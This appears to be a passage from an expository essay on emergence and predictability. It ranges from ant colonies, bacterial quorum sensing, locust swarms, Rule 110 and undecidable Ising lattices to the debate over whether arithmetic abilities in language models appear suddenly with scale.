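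Other ants also change their behaviour with colony size. Army ants hunt in mass raids, in which thousands stream out of the nest, while their relatives with smaller colonies raid in groups. *Colony expansions underlie the evolution of army ant mass raiding* (Chandra, Gal and Kronauer, 2021) found that artificially enlarging these smaller colonies turned their group raids into mass raids.

### When models of the same ants disagree

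Such a forecast also depends on having the right rule for how a single ant behaves. In another experiment, a colony of pavement ants with two identical food sources concentrated on one and then the other instead of using both at once. Calvert and colleagues compared three models that researchers have proposed to explain this behaviour. In two of them, small colonies use both sources and large colonies concentrate on one. In the third, by Hans Föllmer and Alan Kirman, small colonies concentrate on one source and large colonies use both. Calvert and colleagues knew of no experiment that had settled the question.

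In Föllmer and Kirman's model, each ant occasionally changes food source by itself, at a rate s, and otherwise copies ants it meets, at a rate r. Copying tends to bring the whole colony to one source by chance, and then no ants are left at the other source to copy. A small colony stays at one source for a long time because it is rare for any of its ants to change by itself, while in a large colony some ant is nearly always changing, so both sources stay in use. The behaviour changes when the colony has about r/s + 1 ants, which is 51 if r is 1 and s is 0.02.

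The usual analysis of such a model would miss this threshold. If x of the n ants are at the first source, copying moves ants in both directions at the same average rate, so its effects cancel out. This leaves dx/dt = s(n − 2x), which settles at an even split for a colony of any size. This coarse-grained description gets the long-run average right, but the average is the same whether half the colony stays at each source or the whole colony alternates between them.

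### How *Vibrio fischeri* lights up

Beekman and colleagues used a box of fixed size, so larger colonies were also more crowded, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of number from that of density. In *Vibrio fischeri*, density is what matters. The bacterium is dark when it drifts through open sea water, but it glows when it is packed inside the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. In 1970 Kenneth Nealson, Terry Platt and Woodland Hastings reported that a fresh laboratory culture grows for some time before it suddenly begins to make the enzyme that produces light. They proposed that the cells release a substance that switches on their own light genes once enough of it has built up. Biologists now call this quorum sensing, and they have worked out its steps:

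1. Signal: each cell makes a small amount of a molecule called an acyl-homoserine lactone, using an enzyme called LuxI. The molecule passes easily through the cell's membrane.
2. Accumulation: in open water the molecule drifts away. Where many cells share a small space, its concentration rises both outside and inside them.
3. Feedback: at a high enough concentration, the molecule binds to a protein called LuxR, and the pair activates a group of genes. One of these is the gene for LuxI, so the cell makes still more of the signal.
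4. Light: other genes in the group carry the instructions for luciferase, the enzyme that produces light, and for the enzymes that make its fuel.

A calculation shows why the change is abrupt. The concentration of the signal settles at C = pN/k, where p is the amount each cell makes per hour, N is the density of cells and k is the rate at which the signal disappears. Suppose that k is 1, the genes switch on when C reaches 10, and a cell makes one unit of signal per hour when dark and five when lit. A growing population lights up when N reaches 10, and feedback then raises C from 10 to 50. If the population then shrinks, it stays lit until N falls below 2. At densities between 2 and 10, whether the population is lit or dark depends on its history, as with the colony of 700 ants.

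Biologists have tested this account by changing the parts. A sparse culture lights up early if someone adds the signal molecule, which shows that density acts only through the signal's concentration. In 1983 JoAnne Engebrecht, Nealson and Michael Silverman transferred the light genes to *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that does not normally glow, and it produced light only at high density. Someone who knows this circuit would therefore expect a threshold, although nobody could have guessed it from watching a single cell in sea water.

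The bacterial threshold also has a use. Making light takes energy, and one cell's glow is too faint to help the squid, which uses the light to hide its silhouette from predators below. Natural selection has therefore favoured cells that stay dark until they are crowded. The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield questioned in 2002 whether the response evolved to detect crowding, suggesting that cells may instead use such signals to sense how quickly the substances they release drift away. The threshold has a function under either explanation. In ants, selection has presumably shaped how they lay and follow scent, but there is no reason to think it favoured a switch at 600 or 700 ants in particular.

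### The dispute over marching locusts

Young desert locusts cannot fly, but they march together in huge bands. In 2006 Jerome Buhl and colleagues reported that this coordinated marching begins above a critical density. According to Myers, the team put different numbers of locusts into a ring-shaped arena and tracked their movements by computer. They scored each group's alignment as 1 or −1 if all the moving locusts went round the ring in the same direction, and 0 if equal numbers went each way. At low densities the locusts showed no lasting alignment. At intermediate densities they marched together but occasionally all reversed direction. At high densities they kept to one direction for longer than the trials lasted.

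This pattern matched a model that the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues had published in 1995. Each simulated particle moves at a constant speed and repeatedly adopts the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error, much as atoms in a magnet line up with those around them. At low density the errors keep the particles from aligning, so they move in all directions. At high density each particle averages over many neighbours, the errors largely cancel, and the whole group moves together.

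In 2025 Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues challenged both the critical density and the rule in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*. One of them, Iain Couzin, had also worked on the 2006 experiment. The team pointed out that dense groups also tend to be well ordered, so researchers cannot tell from an arena full of real locusts whether a locust responds to density or to order. To separate the two, they used virtual reality. A real locust walked freely on a device that held it in place while projectors surrounded it with 64 virtual locusts. The team could then vary the density of this virtual swarm, from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, independently of how well its members were aligned.

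The real locusts followed the virtual swarm more closely when it was better ordered, and its density made no significant difference. A few well-aligned virtual locusts were enough to make a real one march with them. The experimenters fixed the swarm's order and tested how one locust responded, so this result cannot by itself show how a disordered group becomes ordered.

Sayin and colleagues reanalysed the 2006 data, allowing for statistical effects of group size, and found that alignment did not depend on density there either. Raw alignment scores from small and large groups are not directly comparable, because four locusts that each choose one of two directions at random will all go the same way one time in eight, but forty will almost never do so.

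Sayin and colleagues tested the alignment rule by placing a locust between two virtual bands that marched side by side in the same direction. A locust that copies its neighbours' direction should march with them, but most headed towards one band or the other. In another test, a real locust followed two virtual ones that moved in parallel. When they were close together it stayed midway between them, but beyond a certain gap it followed one of them. This threshold is in the behaviour of a single insect, and the team had expected it from a model of the locust's brain in which the directions towards its neighbours compete until one wins.

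The experiments show that locusts march in ordered bands and confirm that sight keeps a locust in step. When the team returned marked locusts to wild bands in Kenya in 2020, those with painted-over eyes wandered in random directions, while those without antennae kept up. If the reanalysis is right, however, there is no critical density, even though the 2006 model appeared to match the recordings of real groups. Myers had taken that match as proof that the model was valid for locusts. But a model can reproduce the movement of a group while being wrong about its members, and this one would have given the wrong prediction of where a locust between two bands would go.

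## Simple programs whose results must be computed step by step

A programmer may be unable to predict what a program will do despite knowing its rules completely. By contrast, a biologist who wrongly predicts how a band of locusts will move may have the wrong rule for a single locust. Mathematicians have proved that no general method exists for predicting what some very simple programs will do, so the behaviour of these programs is not obvious to any observer.

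### Lovelace, Turing and the atomic pile

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry what they would do. He would assume, for example, that two voltages were equal, and forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

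More care would have prevented surprises of that kind. But Turing also thought the objection rested on the false belief that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, people would learn nothing by working out the consequences of what they know. A programmer can therefore order every step a machine takes, as Lovelace said, without knowing what the result will be.

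Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict the reply to a new number. The challenge was for people who couldn't see the program, since anyone who had it could work out the next reply by following its steps. An AI company's customers are in a similar position if they see a model's answers but not its weights.

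Later in the paper, Turing asked whether a machine could do more than respond briefly to whatever people put into it. He compared an idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. Suppose that each neutron releases *k* more on average. If *k* is below 1, one neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1 the sum has no limit. A larger pile has a higher *k* because fewer neutrons escape through its surface, so there is a critical size above which the reaction keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", but that in a few of them one idea could give rise to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too, and admitted that the analogy was not a convincing argument.

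The pile has a real threshold, which it crosses as its size increases. Physicists can measure *k* in smaller piles and calculate the critical size in advance, so the change is sudden but can be predicted and explained. There is no agreed way to count ideas in minds or machines, so nobody has measured *k* for them.

### A rule with eight entries

We usually learn little about something by failing to predict it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his online notes on emergence that we cannot know that a property is unpredictable, only that we cannot predict it with our present abilities. Proofs that no prediction method exists are an exception, and one of them concerns Rule 110.

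Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life, but its cells form a single row. Each cell is 0 or 1, and all cells change at the same moment. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

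The new values, 01101110, are the number 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name. There are 256 rules of this kind, because each of the eight entries can be 0 or 1. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the rule more briefly: a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay as they are. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first eight steps are:

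```
Start           1
Step 1         11
Step 2        111
Step 3       1101
Step 4      11111
Step 5     110001
Step 6    1110011
Step 7   11010111
Step 8  111111101
```

In step 3, for example, the middle cell of 111 has a 1 on each side and becomes 0, while the 0 just to the left of the group becomes 1. The left edge moves one cell per step, so it is easy to predict that the pattern will be 1,001 cells wide after a thousand steps, but much harder to predict what those cells will contain. In a longer row, small patterns called gliders travel across a repeating background, and when they collide they may pass through each other or turn into something else.

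### Why Rule 110 can run any program

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) by using gliders to build a simple machine called a cyclic tag system. The machine has a tape of Ys and Ns and a list of strings that it cycles through, one per step. At each step it removes the first letter of the tape. If that letter is Y, it adds the current string to the end of the tape; otherwise it adds nothing. With the list "YN, N" and a tape holding only Y, the tape becomes YN, then NN, then N, and finally empty. With a longer list, such a machine can imitate any computer.

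In Cook's construction, one group of gliders represents the tape, and an endless series of gliders arriving from the right represents the list. Collisions remove a letter and then either let the next string through or block it. Another series arrives from the left and fixes the new letters in place. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) supplied details that Cook had left out and confirmed that his construction meets a newer formal definition of universality.

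The proof took years to find even though the rule fits on one line. According to Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book, Wolfram gave the problem to his assistant Cook, who within months became increasingly convinced that nobody would ever prove the conjecture. Wolfram told him to continue, and Cook found the main elements of the proof in 1994.

Universality matters for prediction because Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if that program would stop and stopping if it would not. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot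 exist.

Cook's 2009 paper gives a procedure that turns any program into a starting row for Rule 110. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the program stops. A method that could tell from any starting row whether those fourteen digits will appear could therefore tell whether any program stops. No such method exists, even for an observer who knows the rule completely and has an arbitrarily fast computer.

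Many easier questions can still be answered despite the theorem. A row of 0s stays a row of 0s, and running a million steps shows whether the fourteen digits appear within a million steps. The proof also requires repeating patterns that extend forever on both sides. Esolang's wiki page *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern, such as the single 1 above.

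### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram made a broader claim about systems that do stop, or that people watch only for a limited time. He called a system computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after, say, a million steps without running all million or doing an equally long calculation. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that the definition is somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. Wolfram also based his claim that most complex-looking automata are irreducible on numerical experiments rather than a proof.

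The case against very large shortcuts is stronger for Rule 110. Cook reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a way for the rule to simulate other computers without becoming exponentially slower. A very large shortcut would be a method whose work grew only with the number of digits in the step count, so that skipping a billion steps took hardly longer than skipping a million. If such a method worked from every starting row, it would shorten all other long computations just as drastically. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that this is impossible, though smaller savings remain possible.

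### A magnet whose magnetization nobody can compute

These results concern abstract programs, which leaves open whether they matter for anything a physicist would measure. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) therefore looked in a standard model of a magnet for an undecidable property, meaning one that no method can determine correctly in every case. The title alludes to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that large systems can have properties that are difficult or impossible to deduce from their parts.

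The model, called an Ising lattice, is a grid of spins that are each 0 or 1 and interact only with their nearest neighbours. Its energy is

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

where s_x is the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M_x is the effect of an outside magnetic field. At absolute zero the lattice is in its ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy.

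Gu and colleagues chose the interactions so that the ground state carries out a computation. A simple case is a pair of spins with energy s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂, which is 0 if the spins are equal and 1 if they differ. If a magnetic field holds the first spin at 1, the pair has its lowest energy when the second is also 1, so the second spin copies the first. Larger blocks of spins can perform any logical operation. Gu and colleagues repeated such blocks across the lattice so that successive layers represent successive steps of a cellular automaton. The spins along one edge set the automaton's starting row, and the ground state contains the automaton's entire history.

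They then added "magnifier" blocks, which fill with 0s or 1s depending on a single cell of the automaton. If these blocks are large enough, they determine most of the lattice's magnetization, the share of spins that are 1. Knowing the magnetization would then give the share of the automaton's cells that are 1, averaged over all time. That average can depend on whether an encoded program stops, so the magnetization is undecidable. Gu and colleagues used similar blocks to show that other quantities physicists measure, such as the correlation between spins a fixed distance apart, are also undecidable.

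They also argued that there must be a particular lattice whose magnetization nobody can prove. Otherwise a computer could go through all possible proofs until it found the right one, and the magnetization would be decidable. They concluded that even with a complete theory of elementary particles, we might be able to discover some large-scale properties only by experiment. This is still weaker than Broad's strong emergence, because the interactions and the fixed edge determine the ground state without any further law.

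The lattice has to be infinite, and Gu and colleagues accepted that most scientists regard finite systems as computable. They replied that phase transitions also exist, strictly speaking, only in infinite systems, yet physicists need them to understand real materials. The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists can estimate how quickly a drop of water comes to behave like an infinite body of water as molecules are added. But no general rule could give the size at which a piece of Gu's lattice comes close to the infinite one, because that rule would make the magnetization computable.

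*Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices to "NP-complete" problems about finite ones. A computer can solve these finite problems, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### A threshold that simple systems have already passed

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram suspects that the "threshold of universality" is "remarkably easy to reach". Beyond it, he expects more complicated rules to add little to the complexity of a system's behaviour. According to Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110*, Rule 110 is universal even though it is among the simplest 256 rules possible. People had supposed that universality required complicated rules, the same source says, because the only familiar examples were computers and programming languages.

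If the threshold is universality, AI systems did not need to become large to pass it. COBOL is also universal, given enough memory, yet Chalmers's accounting program did not seem emergent. We can infer little about what a system usually does from its universality, which describes what it can do with a suitable program or starting row. Universality therefore cannot explain why a large language model might surprise its developers more than a small one.

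Christopher Langton, who devised the ant, looked for a control parameter that would show where complex behaviour begins. He used λ, the share of entries in a rule's table that do not produce the inactive state, which is 0 here. Israeli and Goldenfeld report that he found simple behaviour at low values, seemingly random behaviour at high values, and complex moving structures in a narrow range between them, but that later researchers criticised his conclusion. λ alone cannot identify Rule 110. Five of the eight entries are 1 in both Rule 110 and Rule 236, so λ is 5/8 for both, but Rule 236 only fills any single 0 between two 1s and then never changes again.

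### Predicting an automaton on a larger scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld objected that physicists seldom want to know the state of every part. They looked for coarse-grained descriptions of automata by dividing the row into blocks of N cells, replacing each block with a single cell, and seeking a new rule for these larger cells. A description counts only if, for every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then grouping the cells gives the same row as grouping them first and running the new rule once.

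Such a description exists for Rule 146, under which a cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The results look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. A run of five groups that are all 1 therefore shrinks to three, then to one, and then disappears. In the original cells, a block of 15 1s shrinks to nine after three steps and three after six, whatever the scattered cells around it do, as long as the groups next to it are not also all 1s.

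In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, and suspected that more computing power would have produced descriptions for the other 16. They found one for Rule 110, although it contains almost no information. They noted that under this rule the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If each block of five cells counts as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every block after the starting row is 0.

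Anyone can check this from the rule. Suppose 01010 appeared in a later row. Because its first cell is 0, the first and second cells in the previous row were either both 0 or both 1. If both were 0, the second could become 1 only if the third was 1. But a 1 with a 0 on its left stays 1, so the third could not become 0 as the pattern requires. If both were 1, the third must have been 0, or the second would have become 0. For the third to remain 0, the fourth must also have been 0. The fourth could then become 1 only if the fifth was 1, but the fifth would have a 0 on its left and stay 1, and the pattern requires it to become 0. Neither case is possible, so 01010 cannot appear in a later row.

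Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves called this description trivial and looked for a better one. They found one for a universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, whose cells can take 14 values. Its designers had left some entries in the table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that the cell keeps its value. Grouping the cells in pairs gave them a four-value description in which nothing ever changes. It correctly predicts that three kinds of structure will stay where they are, but leaves out the more complicated activity around them. An automaton can therefore be irreducible in its details and still allow some useful prediction on a larger scale.

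### What carries over to a neural network

Rule 110 can run forever, but a neural network does a fixed amount of work each time it processes an input. A language model with ten billion parameters typically needs about 20 billion multiplications and additions to process one token, plus some that depend on the length of the text. This calculation always ends, so the halting problem does not arise for a single token, or for a whole answer if the developer limits the answer's length.

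A developer may also want to know whether any input would make the model reveal a password. Questions of this kind are undecidable for programs in general, by a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 and that Gu and colleagues used in their proof. For a fixed model and inputs of limited length, the developer could in principle try every input. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ inputs of just ten tokens, which is far too many to try. Still, no theorem here rules out a quicker way to answer the question for a particular model.

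Training is more like running an automaton, because each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one left. Nobody knows how to calculate the final weights without making the adjustments, though nobody has proved it impossible. In 1950, Turing proposed a similar method, in which people would write a simple program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Lovelace's remark applies to the training program, because people wrote its steps, but they do not know how to write out the steps for most of what the trained model does.

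Developers rarely need to predict every weight in a model. They can use a scaling law to forecast the loss without knowing the weights, much as Rule 128 can be used to forecast the solid blocks in Rule 146 without tracking the scattered cells. But other properties of the same system may still be unpredictable. In Rule 110, a short argument shows that the pattern 01010 will never return, but no method can determine for every starting row whether 01101001101000 will appear. Experiments on real models are needed to find out whether a particular skill, such as addition, can be forecast as well as the loss.

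## Whether arithmetic appears suddenly as language models grow

Addition is a convenient test of whether developers can forecast what a larger language model will do, because anyone can check the answers and nobody writes the rules of addition into the model. The usual control parameter is the model's size, and the usual order parameter is the share of sums it gets right. In 2022 several research groups concluded that this share jumps once models are large enough. Others have since argued that the jump comes from how those researchers scored the answers.

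### The scores behind the claim

In 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a family of eight language models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested all eight on addition. Some prompts contained only the problem, while others began with one or fifty solved problems. The models' weights stayed the same throughout. The table shows the percentage of sums that the four largest models got right.

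| Parameters | Two-digit sums, fifty examples | Three-digit sums, fifty examples | Three-digit sums, one example | Three-digit sums, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 34.2 |

The scores for three-digit sums with fifty examples became the best-known case of a sudden ability. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) rounded these scores to less than 1 per cent, 8 per cent and 80 per cent, and contrasted them with the smooth fall in loss. They explained that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model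 gives those tokens rises from 0.1 to almost 1, its loss on them falls from 2.3 to almost 0, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023, which is too little to see on a graph.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues generalised from such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they inferred that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. They collected examples from several families of models, most of them built by Google or its sister company DeepMind. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the number of abilities on their list at 137.

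One of their examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The test combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score rose clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore did not claim that an ability appears at a fixed model size. They pointed to 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models did little better than chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, did better with less than half as many parameters. They thought PaLM's training text and its way of splitting up numbers might explain the difference.

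The way a model answers also matters. Fine-tuning models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions began to help at only 40 million parameters. The table shows a similar effect for prompts, since the model with 13 billion parameters got 15 per cent of three-digit sums right after one solved example but hardly any without one. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines emergence as a property of a model family, a task, a measure and a prompt together.

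Wei and colleagues also described a case in which experts misjudged what a larger model would do. In the Word in Context test, a model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had suggested.

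The GPT-3 scores show only roughly where accuracy on addition rises. OpenAI trained no model in the family between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so accuracy could have climbed from 8 to 80 per cent anywhere within that thirteenfold range. A line drawn between the two points on a graph looks steep partly because there are no scores between them.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. A sum earns a point only if every token of the answer is right. Let *p* be the probability that the model gets one token right, and let *L* be the number of tokens in the answer. If errors are independent, then

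p = e^(−loss on the correct token)

accuracy = p^L

The table shows what happens for an answer of five tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |

As the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy on whole answers stays close to zero. At 0.9, accuracy reaches 59 per cent. A graph of wrong tokens would therefore show steady progress even though a graph of fully correct answers would stay almost flat and then climb steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors are not really independent, but thought the approximation was good enough to reproduce the shape of the published curves.

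Small tests make the effect look stronger. A model with a 0.2 chance of getting each token right will produce about one correct five-token answer in 3,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would probably score zero and seem unable to do the task at all.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way, because a model earns the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and four models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the probability of the correct option passes 0.5 at about the same model size on many questions, the average score jumps too.

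*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already found that the loss on correct arithmetic answers falls smoothly as models grow. It also described "phases of learning", using questions about the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave no president much probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks fell even in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they noted that this did not explain why the scores then rose, or let anyone predict when they would.

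### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, improvement with model size was gradual. When they generated more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

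They could use only four models, because OpenAI offered no others to the public at the time, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Results from four models can show that the small ones were improving, but they can't rule out a fairly sudden change between the two largest sizes.

The scoring rule also explains only part of why longer sums are harder. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest model, when given solved examples, scored 80.4 per cent on three-digit addition, 25.5 per cent on four-digit and 9.3 per cent on five-digit. If we treat the digits of an answer as independent, a model with that three-digit score gets each digit right about 93 per cent of the time. At that rate it would score about 75 per cent on four-digit sums and 70 per cent on five-digit ones. It did much worse, so each digit must also have become harder to get right, perhaps because the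 model had more carrying to do.

For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published scores. They used a measure of suddenness from the BIG-Bench project:

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / typical step between neighbouring sizes

The emergence score is the difference between the highest and lowest scores divided by the median step between successive models. It is negative if the highest-scoring model is smaller than the lowest-scoring one. Eight models that improve by equal steps have an emergence score of 7. GPT-3's eight scores on three-digit addition with fifty examples range from 0.15 to 80.4 per cent, with a median step of 0.25 points, which gives 321. The formula does not include model size, so a large gap in size, such as the one between GPT-3's two largest models, can inflate the result.

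BIG-Bench has 39 preferred ways of scoring its tasks, and at most five of them produced high emergence scores. One of Wei's team had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92 per cent of those abilities were scored by either multiple-choice grading or an exact match with the correct answer. This fits the explanation, but the percentage would be easier to interpret if we knew how many tasks used each way of scoring. Several of the 39, such as those for gender bias, suit only a few specialised tasks.

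Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test using LaMDA outputs that BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and scored them again with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

They also created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One kind, an autoencoder, compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Its average error falls gradually as the network grows. But if the experimenter counts an image as rebuilt only when the error is below a fixed limit, the network seems to acquire the ability suddenly. This proves that a scoring rule alone can produce such a jump, but not that it produced every jump on Wei's list.

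Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That claim goes further than his experiments, which tested whether performance changes suddenly as models grow. A skill that improves gradually may still be impossible to infer from a model's weights. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully ruled out emergence.

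Researchers also have a practical reason to keep the strict score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a measure should reflect whether a model has mastered the task, as well as having a convenient mathematical form. An accountant has little use for a total with four of its five digits right. If a model's accuracy rises from 3 to 59 per cent, it has become much more useful, even though the change inside the model was gradual.

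### A threshold in the loss

Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the scoring rule. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, saved copies of their models during training and plotted performance against loss instead of size. They scored each copy on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. On all three measures, performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain value.

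The Brier score makes this result hard to attribute to the scoring. For one question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. One that gives the correct option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each scores 0.12. Any shift from equal probabilities towards the correct answer, however small, lowers the score, so the score has no threshold at which it must jump. A flat stretch followed by a fall suggests that the models had learned almost nothing about the questions until the loss was low enough.

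Du and colleagues therefore proposed to define an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. Size is an unreliable guide to ability partly because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested several newer models on simple addition without fine-tuning them for arithmetic. One with 8 billion parameters got every sum right and one with 7 billion got 99 per cent right, whereas GPT-3 models of about that size could hardly add three-digit numbers.

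An experiment on a simpler task suggests the same thing. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained models of several sizes to continue sequences of numbers, including some that broke off and later resumed. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to continue an interrupted sequence. But nearly all the models acquired this ability at about the same loss, with the smallest as the main exception.

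A threshold in the loss would let developers predict the size they need, but not very precisely. If an ability appears at loss L*, the scaling law L(N) = E + A/N^α gives the required number of parameters:

N* = (A / (L* − E))^(1/α)

When α is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a 10 per cent error in the estimate of L* − E changes the predicted size by a factor of about 2.6. The method also can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown, because researchers must observe the threshold in at least one model before they can use it to make predictions about others.

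Some evidence of sudden change comes from measures that do not depend on right or wrong answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked a small model's output during training and found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range. The jumps suggest that the model reorganised itself, and pass-or-fail scoring could not have caused them. However, they reveal little about arithmetic, because the measures describe the style of the text and the experiment varied the amount of training while keeping the model's size fixed.

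### Solved examples in the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, proposed that most of these abilities are one ability, in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. They compared models with and without such examples, and with and without fine-tuning to follow instructions. Without either, they found little sign of emergent abilities. They concluded that large models combine in-context learning with memory and knowledge of language. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, this means that the abilities are not truly emergent.

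GPT-3's scores support this account only in part. Fifty solved sums raised the largest model's accuracy on three-digit addition from 34 to 80 per cent. But with no examples, the model with 13 billion parameters got only 1.4 per cent right, compared with the largest model's 34 per cent, so something relevant to addition other than the ability to use examples had also improved with size. The examples may mainly show the model what kind of answer to give. The 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with fifty, which would be odd if it were learning how to add from them.

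Lu's account would still matter for forecasting if it held for most tasks, because developers would need to predict one general ability, in-context learning, instead of 137 separate ones. They would also have to explain why in-context learning improves as models grow.

### Runs that differ only by chance

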